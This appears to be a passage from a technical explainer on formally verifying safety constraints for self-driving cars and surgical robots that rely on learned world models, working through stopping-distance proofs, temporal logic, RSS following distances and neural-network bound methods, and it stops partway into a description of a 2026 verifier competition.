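# Formal verification of safety constraints in autonomous vehicles and medical robots that use learned world models

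## Learned models in cars and medical robots, and what a proof about them means

Formal verification is mathematical proof, usually done by computer, that a system obeys a stated rule in every case within a stated set. Chip makers and software engineers have relied on it for decades, but driverless cars and medical robots are harder to verify because much of their behaviour depends on learned models, which engineers fit to data. A car's model predicts where the car will be half a second after a turn of the wheel, and a surgical robot's model predicts how tissue will shift when a gripper pulls on it. The rules to prove are safety constraints, which are conditions that must hold at every moment, such as a minimum distance between the car and a pedestrian or between an instrument tip and an artery. A proof can show that such a constraint holds as long as the learned model predicts correctly.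 How well the proof protects the pedestrian or the patient therefore depends on what it covers and how accurate the model is.

### States, actions and models

Two lists of numbers describe a moving machine at any instant. The state holds what matters about its present condition, such as position and speed. The action holds what the controller commands, such as throttle and steering. A dynamics model is a function $f$ that takes both and returns the state one step later:

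$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$$

A computer predicts further ahead by feeding each predicted state back into $f$ with the next action. If engineers have fitted all or part of $f$ to recorded data, $f$ is a learned dynamics model.

*CAPE* (Ali, Arrafi and colleagues, 2026) fits a learned model to recordings from a simulated racing car. The model's state consists of the car's position, heading, forward and sideways speed, and rate of turn; the action is a throttle command and a steering angle. A neural network takes a short history of speeds and commands and outputs coefficients for the tyres, drivetrain and actuators, which ordinary equations of motion use to calculate the next speeds. Simple physical models may be good enough for gentle driving, but Ali and colleagues point out that they differ greatly from real cars under hard acceleration and close to the limit of the tyres' grip. Emergency stops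 happen under these conditions.

Soft tissue is harder to model, because physical models need stiffness values that surgeons can hardly measure in a living body. In *CADeT* (Hu, Jones and Valdastri, 2026), a robot moves a pancreas that it cannot touch by pulling on the stomach in front of it. The state is the visible shape of the two organs, tracked by a camera, and the action is a small movement of the gripper. A Gaussian process (a statistical method that attaches an uncertainty to each prediction) estimates how much of the stomach's motion reaches the pancreas. If the pancreas stays still, either the organs are not attached to each other or the pancreas is stuck against other anatomy, in which case further pulling compresses it. Both cases look the same on camera, so the controller keeps a probability for each, and the robot makes a small probing movement when neither is clearly more likely.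 Hu and colleagues tested this in simulation and on the da Vinci research kit, a research version of a common surgical robot, with artificial and pig tissue. A proof about such a robot has to cover both cases, because the visible state does not determine what happens next.

A world model extends the idea from the machine to its surroundings. *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026), a robotics tutorial, defines it as a model that predicts the next observation or the next state under candidate actions; the definition covers written equations, neural networks and video generators alike. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *World Models for Embodied Intelligence*, give a formal version, here without its terms for rewards:

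$$p_\theta(z_{t+1:t+H} \mid h_t,\, a_{t:t+H-1})$$

This is the probability of each possible run of future states $z$ over a horizon of $H$ steps, given the history $h$ and the planned actions $a$. The state $z$ can take many forms, such as pixels, object positions, or a latent state, which is a compressed internal description that the model computes from sensor data.

Driving models often need a latent state because a car cannot measure everything that matters, such as the intentions of other drivers or the road behind a parked lorry. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes the usual design. One learned part turns the latest observation, the previous latent state and the previous action into a new latent state. Another predicts the latent state after that. Two more reconstruct the observation and estimate the reward, the score that training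 is meant to raise. This design complicates verification because safety constraints are stated in metres and the numbers in a latent state have no units.

The term "world model" is also used loosely. According to *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), a survey, researchers have applied it to everything from latent dynamics models to video predictors, and even to predictive structure hidden inside large policies, the functions that pick a machine's actions. The survey's definition excludes models that merely generate plausible future images. This restriction suits verification because a proof about steering concerns what follows from each steering command. A video generator whose images look right but respond wrongly to steering can't support such a proof.

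### Three uses of a learned model

According to Wang and colleagues, a planner can use a world model's predictions, a policy can train on them, or an engineer can query the model as a simulator. *Observation-Referenced Tissue Deformation Forecasting with Tool-Driven and Residual Dynamics* (2026) lists similar uses in surgery: synthetic data, policy evaluation and planning. When judging a proof, it helps to sort these uses by where a wrong prediction ends up.

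A model used for planning runs inside the machine. In model predictive control, a common planning method, the computer tries out sequences of actions on the model, carries out the first action of the best sequence, then takes a new measurement and starts again. One of the controllers in CAPE looks 15 steps of 0.02 seconds ahead, or 0.3 seconds. The pancreas controller works on the same principle. A wrong prediction leads to a poor action, and the next measurement gives the computer a chance to correct it, but this does not help if the car is already going too fast to stop.

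A policy can learn by trial and error inside the model instead of on the road or at the operating table. Waymo (2026), the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, uses its Waymo World Model to generate camera and lidar data for simulated drives, including encounters with a tornado and an elephant. Engineers can also replay a recorded drive and change how the car drives, to see whether it could safely have gone ahead where it yielded. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) explains that simulated traffic has to react to the car because a replay in which other vehicles ignore it is poor for both testing and training. Once training ends, the policy can run without the model, but it may retain the model's errors. A policy trained in a model that overestimates tyre grip will brake too late. The survey by Wang and colleagues describes several partial remedies,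 such as keeping the simulated runs short and training towards more conservative objectives.

The most important use of a learned model here is to stand in for the world during verification. A proof needs a description of how the world responds, and a learned model can provide one where nobody has trustworthy equations. In *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK*, Zbinden, Nelson and colleagues (2025) use a video model this way for tests, in place of a surgical robot. The model receives one real camera frame and the policy's next 12 instrument motions and generates the next 12 frames. The policy then selects its next motions from the last generated frame, so it receives no real image after the first. Success rates in the model correlated strongly with those on the real robot for table-top suturing tasks, but Zbinden and colleagues still call real-world evaluation essential as the final step.

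*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes giving a learned world model to a formal verifier. In the paper's example of what can go wrong, a warehouse delivery robot trains mainly in the main corridor and then discovers a shortcut. The model predicts that the shortcut is safe because the training data contain no forklifts there. A verifier that relied only on this model would certify the shortcut, even though the robot could hit a forklift there. Delgrange wants the verifier to mark such routes as uncertified, which requires an estimate of where the model is reliable. The paper is a research agenda and reports no tests of the idea.

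One model can fill two of these roles at once, which makes its errors hard to detect. In CAPE's main experiments, the learned model is part of the predictive controllers and also simulates the car. With the same controller and settings, a simulated lap took 5.82 seconds on the model that Ali and colleagues propose, and 8.80 and 12.99 seconds on two earlier learned models, although all three had learned from the same data. If the controller and the check rely on the same mistake about the tyres, the check will not reveal it. For this sort of reason, Ali and colleagues added experiments that separate the two roles.

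### Proof and testing

The classic argument for proof appears in Dijkstra's *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), which considers a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit whole numbers. Trying all $2^{54}$ possible multiplications, at some tens of microseconds each, would take more than 10,000 years. Any feasible set of tests therefore covers a negligible fraction of them and may miss whole classes of critical inputs. Dijkstra concluded that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that there are none. The alternative is to reason about the structure of the mechanism. The argument is even stronger for a car, because speed and distance vary continuously and the number of situations is infinite.

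*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) defines the verification problem for robots as proving that, for a given set of initial states, a controller and an environment, every resulting trajectory satisfies the specification. The proof represents the environment as a model, which lists the states, the actions and which state can follow which. Model checking, the classic technique for finite models, explores every possible execution and ends with either a proof or a counterexample, meaning a concrete run that breaks the rule. Falsification only searches for a counterexample. It is a good way to find bugs, but failing to find one does not prove that the specification holds. Model checking assumes that a finite model can represent the robot's environment faithfully, which Manganaris and colleagues consider unrealistic in most cases.

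A small example shows what a proof adds. Suppose that a model car brakes at a constant 8 m/s² from some speed between 19 and 21 m/s. With speed $v$ and braking $b$, its stopping distance is

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

Putting the whole range of speeds into the formula gives stopping distances from 22.6 to 27.6 metres, which shows that the car could hit a wall 27 metres away. Testing individual speeds can miss this. A tester who tries only 19.5 and 20.5 m/s gets 23.8 and 26.3 metres and could wrongly conclude that the car will always stop in time, when at 21 m/s it needs 27.6 metres.

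Real systems rarely allow such an exact answer. VALU3S's *Reachability-analysis-based verification for safety-critical hybrid systems*, from a European research project, notes that the exact set of states a system can reach is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can compute it for every system. Verifiers instead compute an over-approximation, which is a set that contains every possible outcome and perhaps some impossible ones. For the model car, this might be the range from 22 to 29 metres. If the wall is 30 metres away, every outcome in the set is safe and the proof succeeds. If the wall is 28 metres away, the car would still stop in time, but the over-approximation includes a collision, so the verifier cannot give a proof.

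A method is sound if it never calls an unsafe case safe. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the constraint or finds a counterexample. The verifier that gets stuck on the wall at 28 metres is sound but incomplete. Soundness matters more for safety, because a false proof may lead to a death, while a false alarm wastes effort. Too many false alarms still make a verifier useless in practice, so much of the research aims for tighter over-approximations.

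### Three kinds of claim

"Verified" and "safe" appear in print over very different sorts of evidence. Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, in *Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook, treat falsification, the estimation of failure probabilities and formal reachability analysis as separate techniques, and the results differ in kind too. Three engineers who study the same braking system might report:

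- For every speed up to 20 m/s, the model car stops within 26 metres.
- With 95% confidence, at most one stop in 1,000 takes longer than 26 metres.
- In 500 stops on a test track, the longest took 24.8 metres.

The claim about every speed is a theorem. It has no exceptions, and it is about the model.

The claim with a probability in it rests on a sample and a statistical assumption. If each stop fails with probability $p$, the chance of $n$ stops without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. This falls to 5% when $n$ is about $3/p$, so the engineer needs about 3,000 stops without a failure to claim, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is no more than 1 in 1,000. Researchers at the RAND Corporation applied the same arithmetic to driverless cars. They calculated, as *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports, that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a failure to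 show, with 95% confidence, a rate of no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. In the RAND report, *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before release, since existing fleets would need tens and sometimes hundreds of years. The calculation also assumes that $p$ stays constant, but new software or a first winter in a snowy city can change it.

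The test-track claim is a record of what happened. In Waymo's record, which covers more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance. Waymo puts the reduction in serious-injury crashes at 95%. This is evidence about real cars on real streets, which no theorem about a model can provide. But the figures describe the software, cities and weather of those miles, and they don't guarantee what will happen in a particular future situation.

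A claim's strength is separate from where it holds. The success rates in the surgical video model are also observations, but of the model, so Zbinden and colleagues compared them with the real robot's performance. Similarly, a failure probability estimated from a million simulated drives applies to the simulator.

### A car that stops in 25 metres

Suppose a car is travelling at exactly 20 m/s (72 km/h), and its learned model predicts braking at 8 m/s². The formula gives a stopping distance of $400/16 = 25$ metres. A verifier correctly proves that if the car starts to brake 26 metres from an obstacle, it stops before reaching it, with a metre to spare.

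But the road is wet, so the car can brake at only 6 m/s² and needs $400/12 = 33.3$ metres to stop. It hits the obstacle after 26 metres, still moving at $\sqrt{400 - 2 \cdot 6 \cdot 26} \approx 9.4$ m/s, or about 34 km/h. The proof contains no error, but it applies only to a car that brakes at 8 m/s².

The spare metre is a small margin. It allows for deceleration as low as $400/52 \approx 7.7$ m/s², so a model error of 4% uses it up. So does a delay of 0.05 seconds before the brakes engage, because the car travels a metre in that time.

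One repair is to prove safety for every braking strength from 6 to 8 m/s² instead of a single value, which raises the safe distance to 33.3 metres. This is the standard approach, and it works if the range is right. On ice, at 2 m/s², the car needs 100 metres, and the new proof fails as the old one did. Someone has to justify the range, and the car has to detect when its braking strength falls outside it. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) likewise argues that any vehicle that engineers have validated under stated conditions must keep checking whether those conditions still hold, and what follows for safe operation if they do not. Widening the range also has a drawback, because a car that always allows for ice will hardly move in traffic.

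The 26-metre guarantee can fail even if the model has the friction right. The constraint must require the front bumper to stop short of the obstacle, and it must allow for an obstacle that moves, such as a pedestrian. If a neural network predicts the braking, the verifier needs a bound on the network's output for every input in the range, because checking only some of them is testing. That bound covers one prediction, but a stop from 20 m/s takes 2.5 seconds, or 125 predictions of 0.02 seconds each, and uncertainty can grow at every one. The 26 metres is also a measurement from a camera or lidar. If the true distance is 24 metres, the car hits the obstacle even on a dry road that matches the model perfectly. Any guarantee about a real car or surgical robot therefore depends on the constraint, the bound on the network, the uncertainty accumulated over time, the sensor's accuracy and how well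 the model matches the real world.

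## Writing a safety constraint as a formula

A verifier needs a constraint that a computer can evaluate in any state, usually a function that is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. Engineers can write some of these functions in one line. For other requirements, such as not damaging tissue, nobody has a good formula, so engineers may have to use a classifier trained on examples instead.

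### Distances and forbidden regions

Suppose a car must stay at least 2 metres from a pedestrian. If $d$ is the distance between them in metres, the constraint is $d - 2 \geq 0$.

A forbidden region works in much the same way. To keep a surgical instrument away from a blood vessel, an engineer can enclose a piece of the vessel in a sphere with centre $c$ and radius $r$, and require that the position $p$ of the instrument's tip satisfies

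$$h(p) = \lVert p - c \rVert^2 - r^2 > 0$$

If the sphere has a radius of 5 mm and its centre is at the origin, a tip at (4, 4, 0) gives 32 − 25 = 7, so it is outside. A tip at (3, 3, 2) gives 22 − 25 = −3, so it is inside. Only the sign has a direct meaning, because the 7 is in square millimetres and the real clearance is about 0.7 mm. Engineers accept this because squaring removes a square root and leaves a polynomial, which many proof tools handle more easily. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) uses the same expression for a simulated car that has to stay outside a circle of radius 0.5 metres.

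Even this simple formula can leave out something important. A vessel is a tube, so the engineer needs a row of spheres, and the tip must stay outside all of them. The instrument's shaft can press on the vessel while the tip is well clear. The vessel also moves when the patient breathes, so a fixed $c$ is soon wrong. A proof won't reveal these omissions, because it only covers the function the engineer wrote down.

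### Rules that extend over time

Many requirements are about what happens over several seconds. Signal temporal logic, which Maler and Nickovic introduced in 2004, is a common language for them. Its building blocks are inequalities such as $d \geq 2$, which engineers join with "and", "or", "not" and "implies". As Manganaris and colleagues explain, it adds operators for time: $\mathbf{G}$ for "always", $\mathbf{F}$ for "eventually" and $\mathbf{U}$ for "until", each with an optional time interval. Two examples, with time in seconds and the car's speed $v$ in m/s:

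$$\mathbf{G}_{[0,5]}\,(d \geq 2) \qquad\qquad \mathbf{G}\,\big(d < 5 \Rightarrow \mathbf{F}_{[0,3]}\,(v < 2)\big)$$

The formula on the left requires a distance of at least 2 metres throughout the next five seconds. The one on the right requires that whenever the car is within 5 metres of the pedestrian, its speed drops below 2 m/s at some point in the following three seconds.

Signal temporal logic also has a robustness score, which measures by how much a trajectory passes or fails. A computer builds the score up from the parts of the formula:

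| Formula | Score |
|---|---|
| $d \geq 2$ | $d - 2$ |
| not A | minus the score of A |
| A and B | the smaller of the two scores |
| A or B | the larger of the two scores |
| always A | the smallest score of A in the interval |
| eventually A | the largest score of A in the interval |

If the distances at one-second intervals are 6, 4, 2.5, 3, 5 and 7 metres, the trajectory scores 0.5 under the rule on the left, because the smallest distance is 0.5 metres above the 2-metre minimum. If the smallest distance were 1.8 metres, the score would be −0.2 and the trajectory would fail.

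This score is useful when the trajectory comes from an imperfect model. According to *Robust Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications using Average Space Robustness* (2016), the score is a lower bound on how far a signal can shift before the verdict changes. So if a learned model predicts a trajectory with a score of 0.5, and its predicted distances are off by at most 0.4 metres, the real trajectory also passes.

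However, the standard score for an "always" rule counts only the worst moment, so a violation lasting a tenth of a second scores the same as one lasting five seconds if both are equally deep. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, propose a score that combines the depth of a violation with its timing. The score can also depend on the choice of units. Suppose the car is 4 metres from the pedestrian and its lowest speed over the next three seconds is 2.5 m/s. "A implies B" means "not A, or B", so the score of the speed rule at that moment is the larger of −1 (metres) and −0.5 (m/s), which is −0.5. With speed in km/h, the second number becomes −1.8 and the score becomes −1, although the car's behaviour is the same. Sakano, An and colleagues (2025), in *ROVER*, therefore interpret scores one rule at a time.

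Scoring a trajectory is still a form of testing. In one of their two case studies, Sakano and colleagues score 100 recorded runs of a driving policy in a Mario Kart game, though they call their method verification.

Rules can also conflict. In an example from Halder and colleagues, a broken-down vehicle blocks the lane, so a car can either stay within its lane markings or make progress, but not both. They rank the rules, with collision avoidance at the top, and their planner uses a lower rule only to choose between trajectories that tie on all the higher ones. Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, likewise wants a car to cross a lane line if this avoids a crash without causing another. The formula has to include these exceptions, or a verifier will count a correct swerve as a violation.

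### A safe following distance

German traffic law requires drivers to keep far enough back to stop safely even if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. *SanDRA* (2025), a paper on automated driving with language models, writes this as a logical rule that if another vehicle is ahead of the car, the gap between them must exceed $d_{\text{safe}}$. The rule is logically simple, but someone must still specify $d_{\text{safe}}$ in metres.

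The best-known example is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) developed at Mobileye and described in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. RSS covers, for example, two cars in one lane, the rear one at speed $v_r$ and the front one at $v_f$. In the worst case RSS allows for, the front car suddenly brakes at its maximum rate $b_f$. The rear car accelerates at rate $a$ during its response time $\rho$, then brakes at a rate of at least $b_r$, which is lower than $b_f$.

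During the response time the rear car covers $v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2$ and reaches a speed of $v_r + a\rho$. Braking from that speed takes a further $(v_r + a\rho)^2 / 2b_r$. The front car meanwhile covers $v_f^2/2b_f$ before it stops. It's enough to compare the positions at the start and at the end: if the two speeds are ever equal, the front car is the slower one from then on, so the gap only shrinks until both cars have stopped. The smallest safe gap is therefore

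$$d_{\min} = \max\left(0,\; v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}\right)$$

Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) and the rear car has a response time of 0.5 seconds. The values of $a$, $b_r$ and $b_f$ are 2, 4 and 8 m/s², which Hasuo (2022) quotes as sample values in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*. The rear car covers 15.25 metres before it brakes, reaching 31 m/s, and then needs 120.1 metres to stop. The front car stops in 56.25 metres, so the safe gap is about 79 metres.

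About half of that gap comes from assuming that the rear car brakes gently, since Hasuo describes $b_r$ as comfortable braking. If the rear car brakes at 6 m/s² instead, its braking distance falls to 80.1 metres and the safe gap to 39 metres. A learned dynamics model matters most for the value of $b_r$, because a model that overestimates tyre grip makes the gap too short.

RSS also specifies what to do when the gap becomes too small. The car may carry on for at most the response time, without accelerating harder than $a$, and must then brake at $b_r$ or more until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car which always does this never hits the car in front, if the assumptions hold. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) proves the same kind of result in KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about systems with continuous motion. RSS helps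 verification by turning a question about the future into a condition on present speeds and positions. A verifier has to show that at every moment either the gap is safe or the car is carrying out a response that it began in time. Hasuo points out that this is still hard to prove for a controller that contains machine learning.

### Assumptions about other drivers

The number $b_f$ is an assumption about how hard someone else's car can brake. If the rear car keeps the 39-metre gap but the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the front car stops in 11 metres less than the formula allows for. In the worst case, the rear car then hits it at 11.6 m/s, or about 42 km/h. The theorem also assumes that the front car doesn't reverse, and Hasuo's version explicitly excludes the case where a comet hits the front car and stops it dead.

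In the worst case, $b_f$ is infinite, so every car ahead counts as a stationary object and the 79-metre gap grows to 135 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that normal traffic could not flow under such a rule. They add that a car surrounded by others on a wide highway can't protect itself if its neighbours steer into it, and could avoid this situation only by staying in the parking lot. Human drivers also rely on others to behave reasonably, and the law requires them to take reasonable care (the "duty of care"). Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues intend RSS to make one interpretation of that duty precise. They want regulators to set the parameters, and they note that there would be no accidents if everybody kept to the rules.

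Hasuo describes the rules as contracts that each driver must keep and may rely on others to keep. After a crash, the contracts help identify who was at fault. He thinks this would remove an obstacle to deployment, since the limits of manufacturers' liability are currently unclear.

These are good reasons to drive on such assumptions, but they don't make the assumptions true. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model* states that a car which follows RSS will never cause an accident. This is true only under the rules' own definition of "cause", and a passenger can still be badly hurt in a crash for which the car was not to blame. The choice of parameters also depends partly on social norms. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) observes that RSS draws a line between assertive and aggressive driving, which depends on what a particular society accepts. The theorem above covers only two cars in one lane. Cutting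 in, crossings and pedestrians each need their own rule and proof, and Hasuo expects a comprehensive set to take enormous effort.

### Constraints that resist formulas

Some legal terms are too vague for a single threshold. A project described in the *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023) turned German highway law into 111 formal rules, each with one version that detects definite compliance and another that detects definite violation. For example, if a rule required "moderate speed", 30 km/h might definitely comply and 60 km/h definitely violate it, with the speeds in between left undecided.

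A safety constraint is hard to write as a formula when nobody knows which quantity to measure or what limit to set. An engineer can limit the force of a surgical gripper, but the force that tears tissue varies between organs and patients, so a single limit may be too high for fragile tissue and too low to move other tissue. Nakamura and colleagues gave a robot arm the task of picking up an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. They judged that a function describing the failures would be extremely difficult to write, even if the position of every sweet were known.

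A police officer's gesture is a different sort of problem. In November 2026 Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles, as Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports, because they had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. The rule about staying stopped is easy to write in temporal logic:

$$\mathbf{G}\,\big(\text{held} \Rightarrow (v = 0)\;\mathbf{U}\;\text{released}\big)$$

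The difficulty is that "held" and "released" have no formula in terms of camera pixels. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* lists some of the cases a definition would have to settle. The car may lose sight of the officer, or the person waving may not be an officer. The officer may also direct the car onto a highway where it isn't allowed to drive.

### A classifier in place of a formula

The usual substitute is a classifier, a function $\ell(z)$ that engineers train to be positive for safe latent states and negative for failures. For the bag of Skittles, Nakamura and colleagues recorded 1,000 random motions, 150 successful lifts and 150 lifts that spilled. They labelled the visible failures by hand and trained a small network on the labels. A person who can recognise a spill can therefore specify the constraint even if they can't define it. *AnySafe* (2025) lets a user use an image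 to specify what the robot should avoid while it is in use.

A threshold often remains, but it is set when the data are labeled. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025), Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy count a pour as a spill if more than five grains of rice are visible outside the bottle. That is reasonable for rice, but a surgeon who labels images of tissue damage has to make a similar choice with more at stake and probably less agreement among colleagues.

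The engineer can no longer be sure that the proof rules out the real hazard. Suppose a verifier proves that $\ell(z)$ stays positive in every state the robot can reach. If the classifier gives a positive score to some states in which sweets are falling out, the proof is still correct, but the robot can still spill them. Nakamura and colleagues say that even a perfectly computed solution would give an assurance only relative to the data used to train the world model and the classifier. When they used the classifier in a filter that overrides risky actions, it cut spills by 63.6% for a poorly trained policy, but about a quarter of the runs still ended in a spill.

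Some mistakes come from missing information. Kim and colleagues had a robot hold a pan of wax over a hotplate and lift it before the wax passed 72°C. The robot lifted the pan in time in all 20 trials when it had both an infrared and an ordinary camera, but failed in 85% of trials with the ordinary camera alone, because temperature hardly shows in a colour image. A classifier's overall accuracy can hide this problem. A simple classifier on the ordinary camera's encoded images was 87% accurate, but most of the images were safe. When safe and unsafe images counted equally, its accuracy was 63%.

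More training of the classifier can't fix this if the latent state has already lost the information. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) show that if a safe and an unsafe state have the same latent state, any rule based on the latent state and the action must get one of them wrong. To measure how many safe actions such a rule must refuse, they group similar latent states and actions into cells and count the safe examples whose cell also contains an unsafe one. If 150 of 1,000 safe examples share a cell with an unsafe one, a rule that makes one decision per cell has to refuse at least 15% of the safe actions to avoid accepting any of the recorded unsafe ones.

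A classifier can also have a statistical guarantee instead of a proof. Mootz and colleagues set the classifier's threshold using unsafe examples held out of training, so that it accepts a new unsafe action with at most a chosen probability. The guarantee holds even for a bad classifier, though a bad one typically rejects more safe actions. But new cases must be statistically similar to the held-out examples, and the probability is an average, so the limit may not hold for a particular patient or junction.

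Engineers who need a proof about the hazard itself can use a stricter formula, much as the German project wrote a version of each rule that detects only definite compliance. For example, a robot that never tilts an open bottle by more than a few degrees won't spill rice from it, and a verifier can check the angle, but this limit also prevents the robot from pouring.

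## Proving bounds on a single neural network

Suppose a learned braking model takes a car's speed, brake pressure and a few other measurements, and outputs a deceleration. Proving that the car stops in time requires a lower bound on the deceleration that holds for every combination of measurements in a stated range. Testing individual combinations can miss the worst one, so a verifier computes a bound for the whole range at once.

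Most methods assume a network made of layers. Each layer computes sums of its inputs using fixed weights, adds a constant to each sum, and applies a simple function to each result. This function is usually ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The weighted sums are easy to bound, but ReLU is harder because it behaves differently on either side of zero, and the range of inputs to a ReLU often covers both sides.

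### Intervals and straight lines

The fastest method, interval arithmetic, replaces every number in the network with a lower and an upper limit. If one number lies in [1, 2] and another in [3, 5], their sum lies in [4, 7]. Multiplying by a negative weight swaps the limits, and ReLU raises any negative limit to zero. The calculation takes about as long as running the network twice.

Its weakness shows in a network with only two ReLUs:

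$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x), \qquad -1 \le x \le 1$$

Both $x$ and $-x$ lie in [−1, 1], so interval arithmetic bounds each term by [0, 1] and the sum by [0, 2]. But $y$ is the absolute value of $x$, so it never exceeds 1. The sum could reach 2 only if $x$ were 1 in the first term and −1 in the second, which interval arithmetic allows because it treats the two terms as unrelated.

Splitting the range of $x$ at 0 solves the problem. For $x$ in [−1, 0], the first term is 0 and the second lies in [0, 1]. For $x$ in [0, 1], the first term lies in [0, 1] and the second is 0. In both cases $y$ lies in [0, 1], which is the true range.

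Linear relaxation gets the same answer without a split. It traps each ReLU between two straight lines. If the input $a$ of a ReLU can lie anywhere between a negative number $l$ and a positive number $u$, then

$$\alpha a \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(a) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(a-l)}{u-l}$$

for any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. With $l = -1$ and $u = 1$, the upper lines for the two terms are $(x+1)/2$ and $(1-x)/2$. Adding them cancels the $x$ and leaves exactly 1. With $\alpha = 0$, the lower lines add up to 0. The method succeeds because it writes both bounds in terms of the same $x$.

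CROWN, published in 2018, applies this idea to deep networks. It works backward from the output, replacing each layer's ReLUs with their lines until only a weighted sum of the inputs is left. The largest value of this sum is easy to find because it occurs when each input with a positive weight is at the top of its range and each input with a negative weight is at the bottom.

Lines are not always enough. Suppose engineers clip a command so that it never exceeds 0.5:

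$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5), \qquad -1 \le x \le 1$$

Interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 1. Linear relaxation uses the upper line for the first term and the lower line for the second, so $y \le (x+1)/2 - \alpha(x - 0.5)$. This bound is still 1 with $\alpha = 0$ but falls to 0.75 with $\alpha = 1/2$, the best choice. A later version, α-CROWN, searches for good slopes automatically, but no slope lowers the bound in this example to the true maximum of 0.5.

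### Exact methods

An exact method keeps the bend in each ReLU. One way is to give every undecided ReLU a switch $\delta$ that is either 0 or 1. The output $z$ of the ReLU then has to satisfy

$$z \ge 0, \qquad z \ge a, \qquad z \le u\,\delta, \qquad z \le a - l\,(1-\delta)$$

These conditions force $z = a$ when $\delta$ is 1 and $z = 0$ when $\delta$ is 0. The result is a mixed-integer program, a standard type of optimisation problem that commercial software can solve. If $\delta$ can also take fractional values between 0 and 1, the conditions allow everything between the ReLU and its upper line, which is linear relaxation again.

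Satisfiability solvers are also exact. They treat each ReLU as the logical statement that either $a$ is positive and $z = a$, or $a$ is negative and $z = 0$. The solver searches for a set of choices that breaks the safety constraint, or shows that none exists. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, warn that both kinds of solver are complicated programs whose shortcuts can break soundness. They also describe how to reduce the work by first bounding the input of every ReLU with a method that needs little computation. Any ReLU whose input stays on one side of zero then needs no switch.

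In branch and bound, the verifier starts with a bound that is quick to compute. If this is too loose to prove the constraint, the verifier splits the problem and bounds each part separately. It drops the parts it has proved and splits the rest again. For the clipped command, one split at $x = 0$ is enough. Below zero, both terms are 0. Above zero, the first term is $x$, so the bound becomes $x - \alpha(x - 0.5)$, and $\alpha = 1$ gives exactly 0.5.

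A verifier can split the range of an input, as here, or split a ReLU into its "on" and "off" cases. Splitting inputs works well when there are few of them. Halving the range of each input gives 32 boxes for five inputs but $2^{3072}$ for a small image with 3,072 inputs, so verifiers of image networks usually split ReLUs. Once every ReLU is fixed, the network is a weighted sum and its bound is exact. Branch and bound is therefore complete for ReLU networks, but 100 undecided ReLUs could require $2^{100}$ cases, so in practice the method relies on dropping most branches early.

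### Why the exact problem is hard

In 2017 Katz and colleagues proved that exact verification is NP-complete for ReLU networks. Checking a proposed counterexample is quick, but a method that quickly found one whenever one exists would also give a fast way to solve a huge family of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

A ReLU network can encode a logic puzzle, which explains the result. Suppose that a puzzle has many conditions such as "A or B or not C". Let an input be 1 if its statement is true and 0 if it is false. Then

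$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_C - x_A - x_B)$$

is 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds. The sum of these terms over all the conditions is 0 exactly when the inputs solve the puzzle. Inputs could also be fractions, so the network needs a second output that adds up $x - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1)$ over all inputs. For $x$ between 0 and 1, this term is 0 only at the two ends. A verifier that can tell whether both outputs can be 0 together can tell whether the puzzle has a solution.

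The yearly competition for neural network verifiers includes 100 networks that encode random puzzles of this type, with up to 100 statements each. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that four of the tools solved all 100. This is consistent with the theorem, which is about the worst case as networks grow. The theorem rules out a method that is fast on every network, unless the whole family of problems turns out to be easy, but a particular braking model may still take only two seconds to verify.

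The theorem also doesn't apply to incomplete methods such as linear relaxation, which always finishes quickly but may give a bound too loose to prove anything. Complete verifiers run with a time limit, so they too can end without an answer. Their running time depends more on how many ReLUs stay undecided over the chosen range than on the size of the network.

### The 2026 competition

Thirteen tools competed in 2026. The main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 tasks, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The organisers ran all the tools on cloud computers of equal cost. A tool earned 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for each wrong answer.

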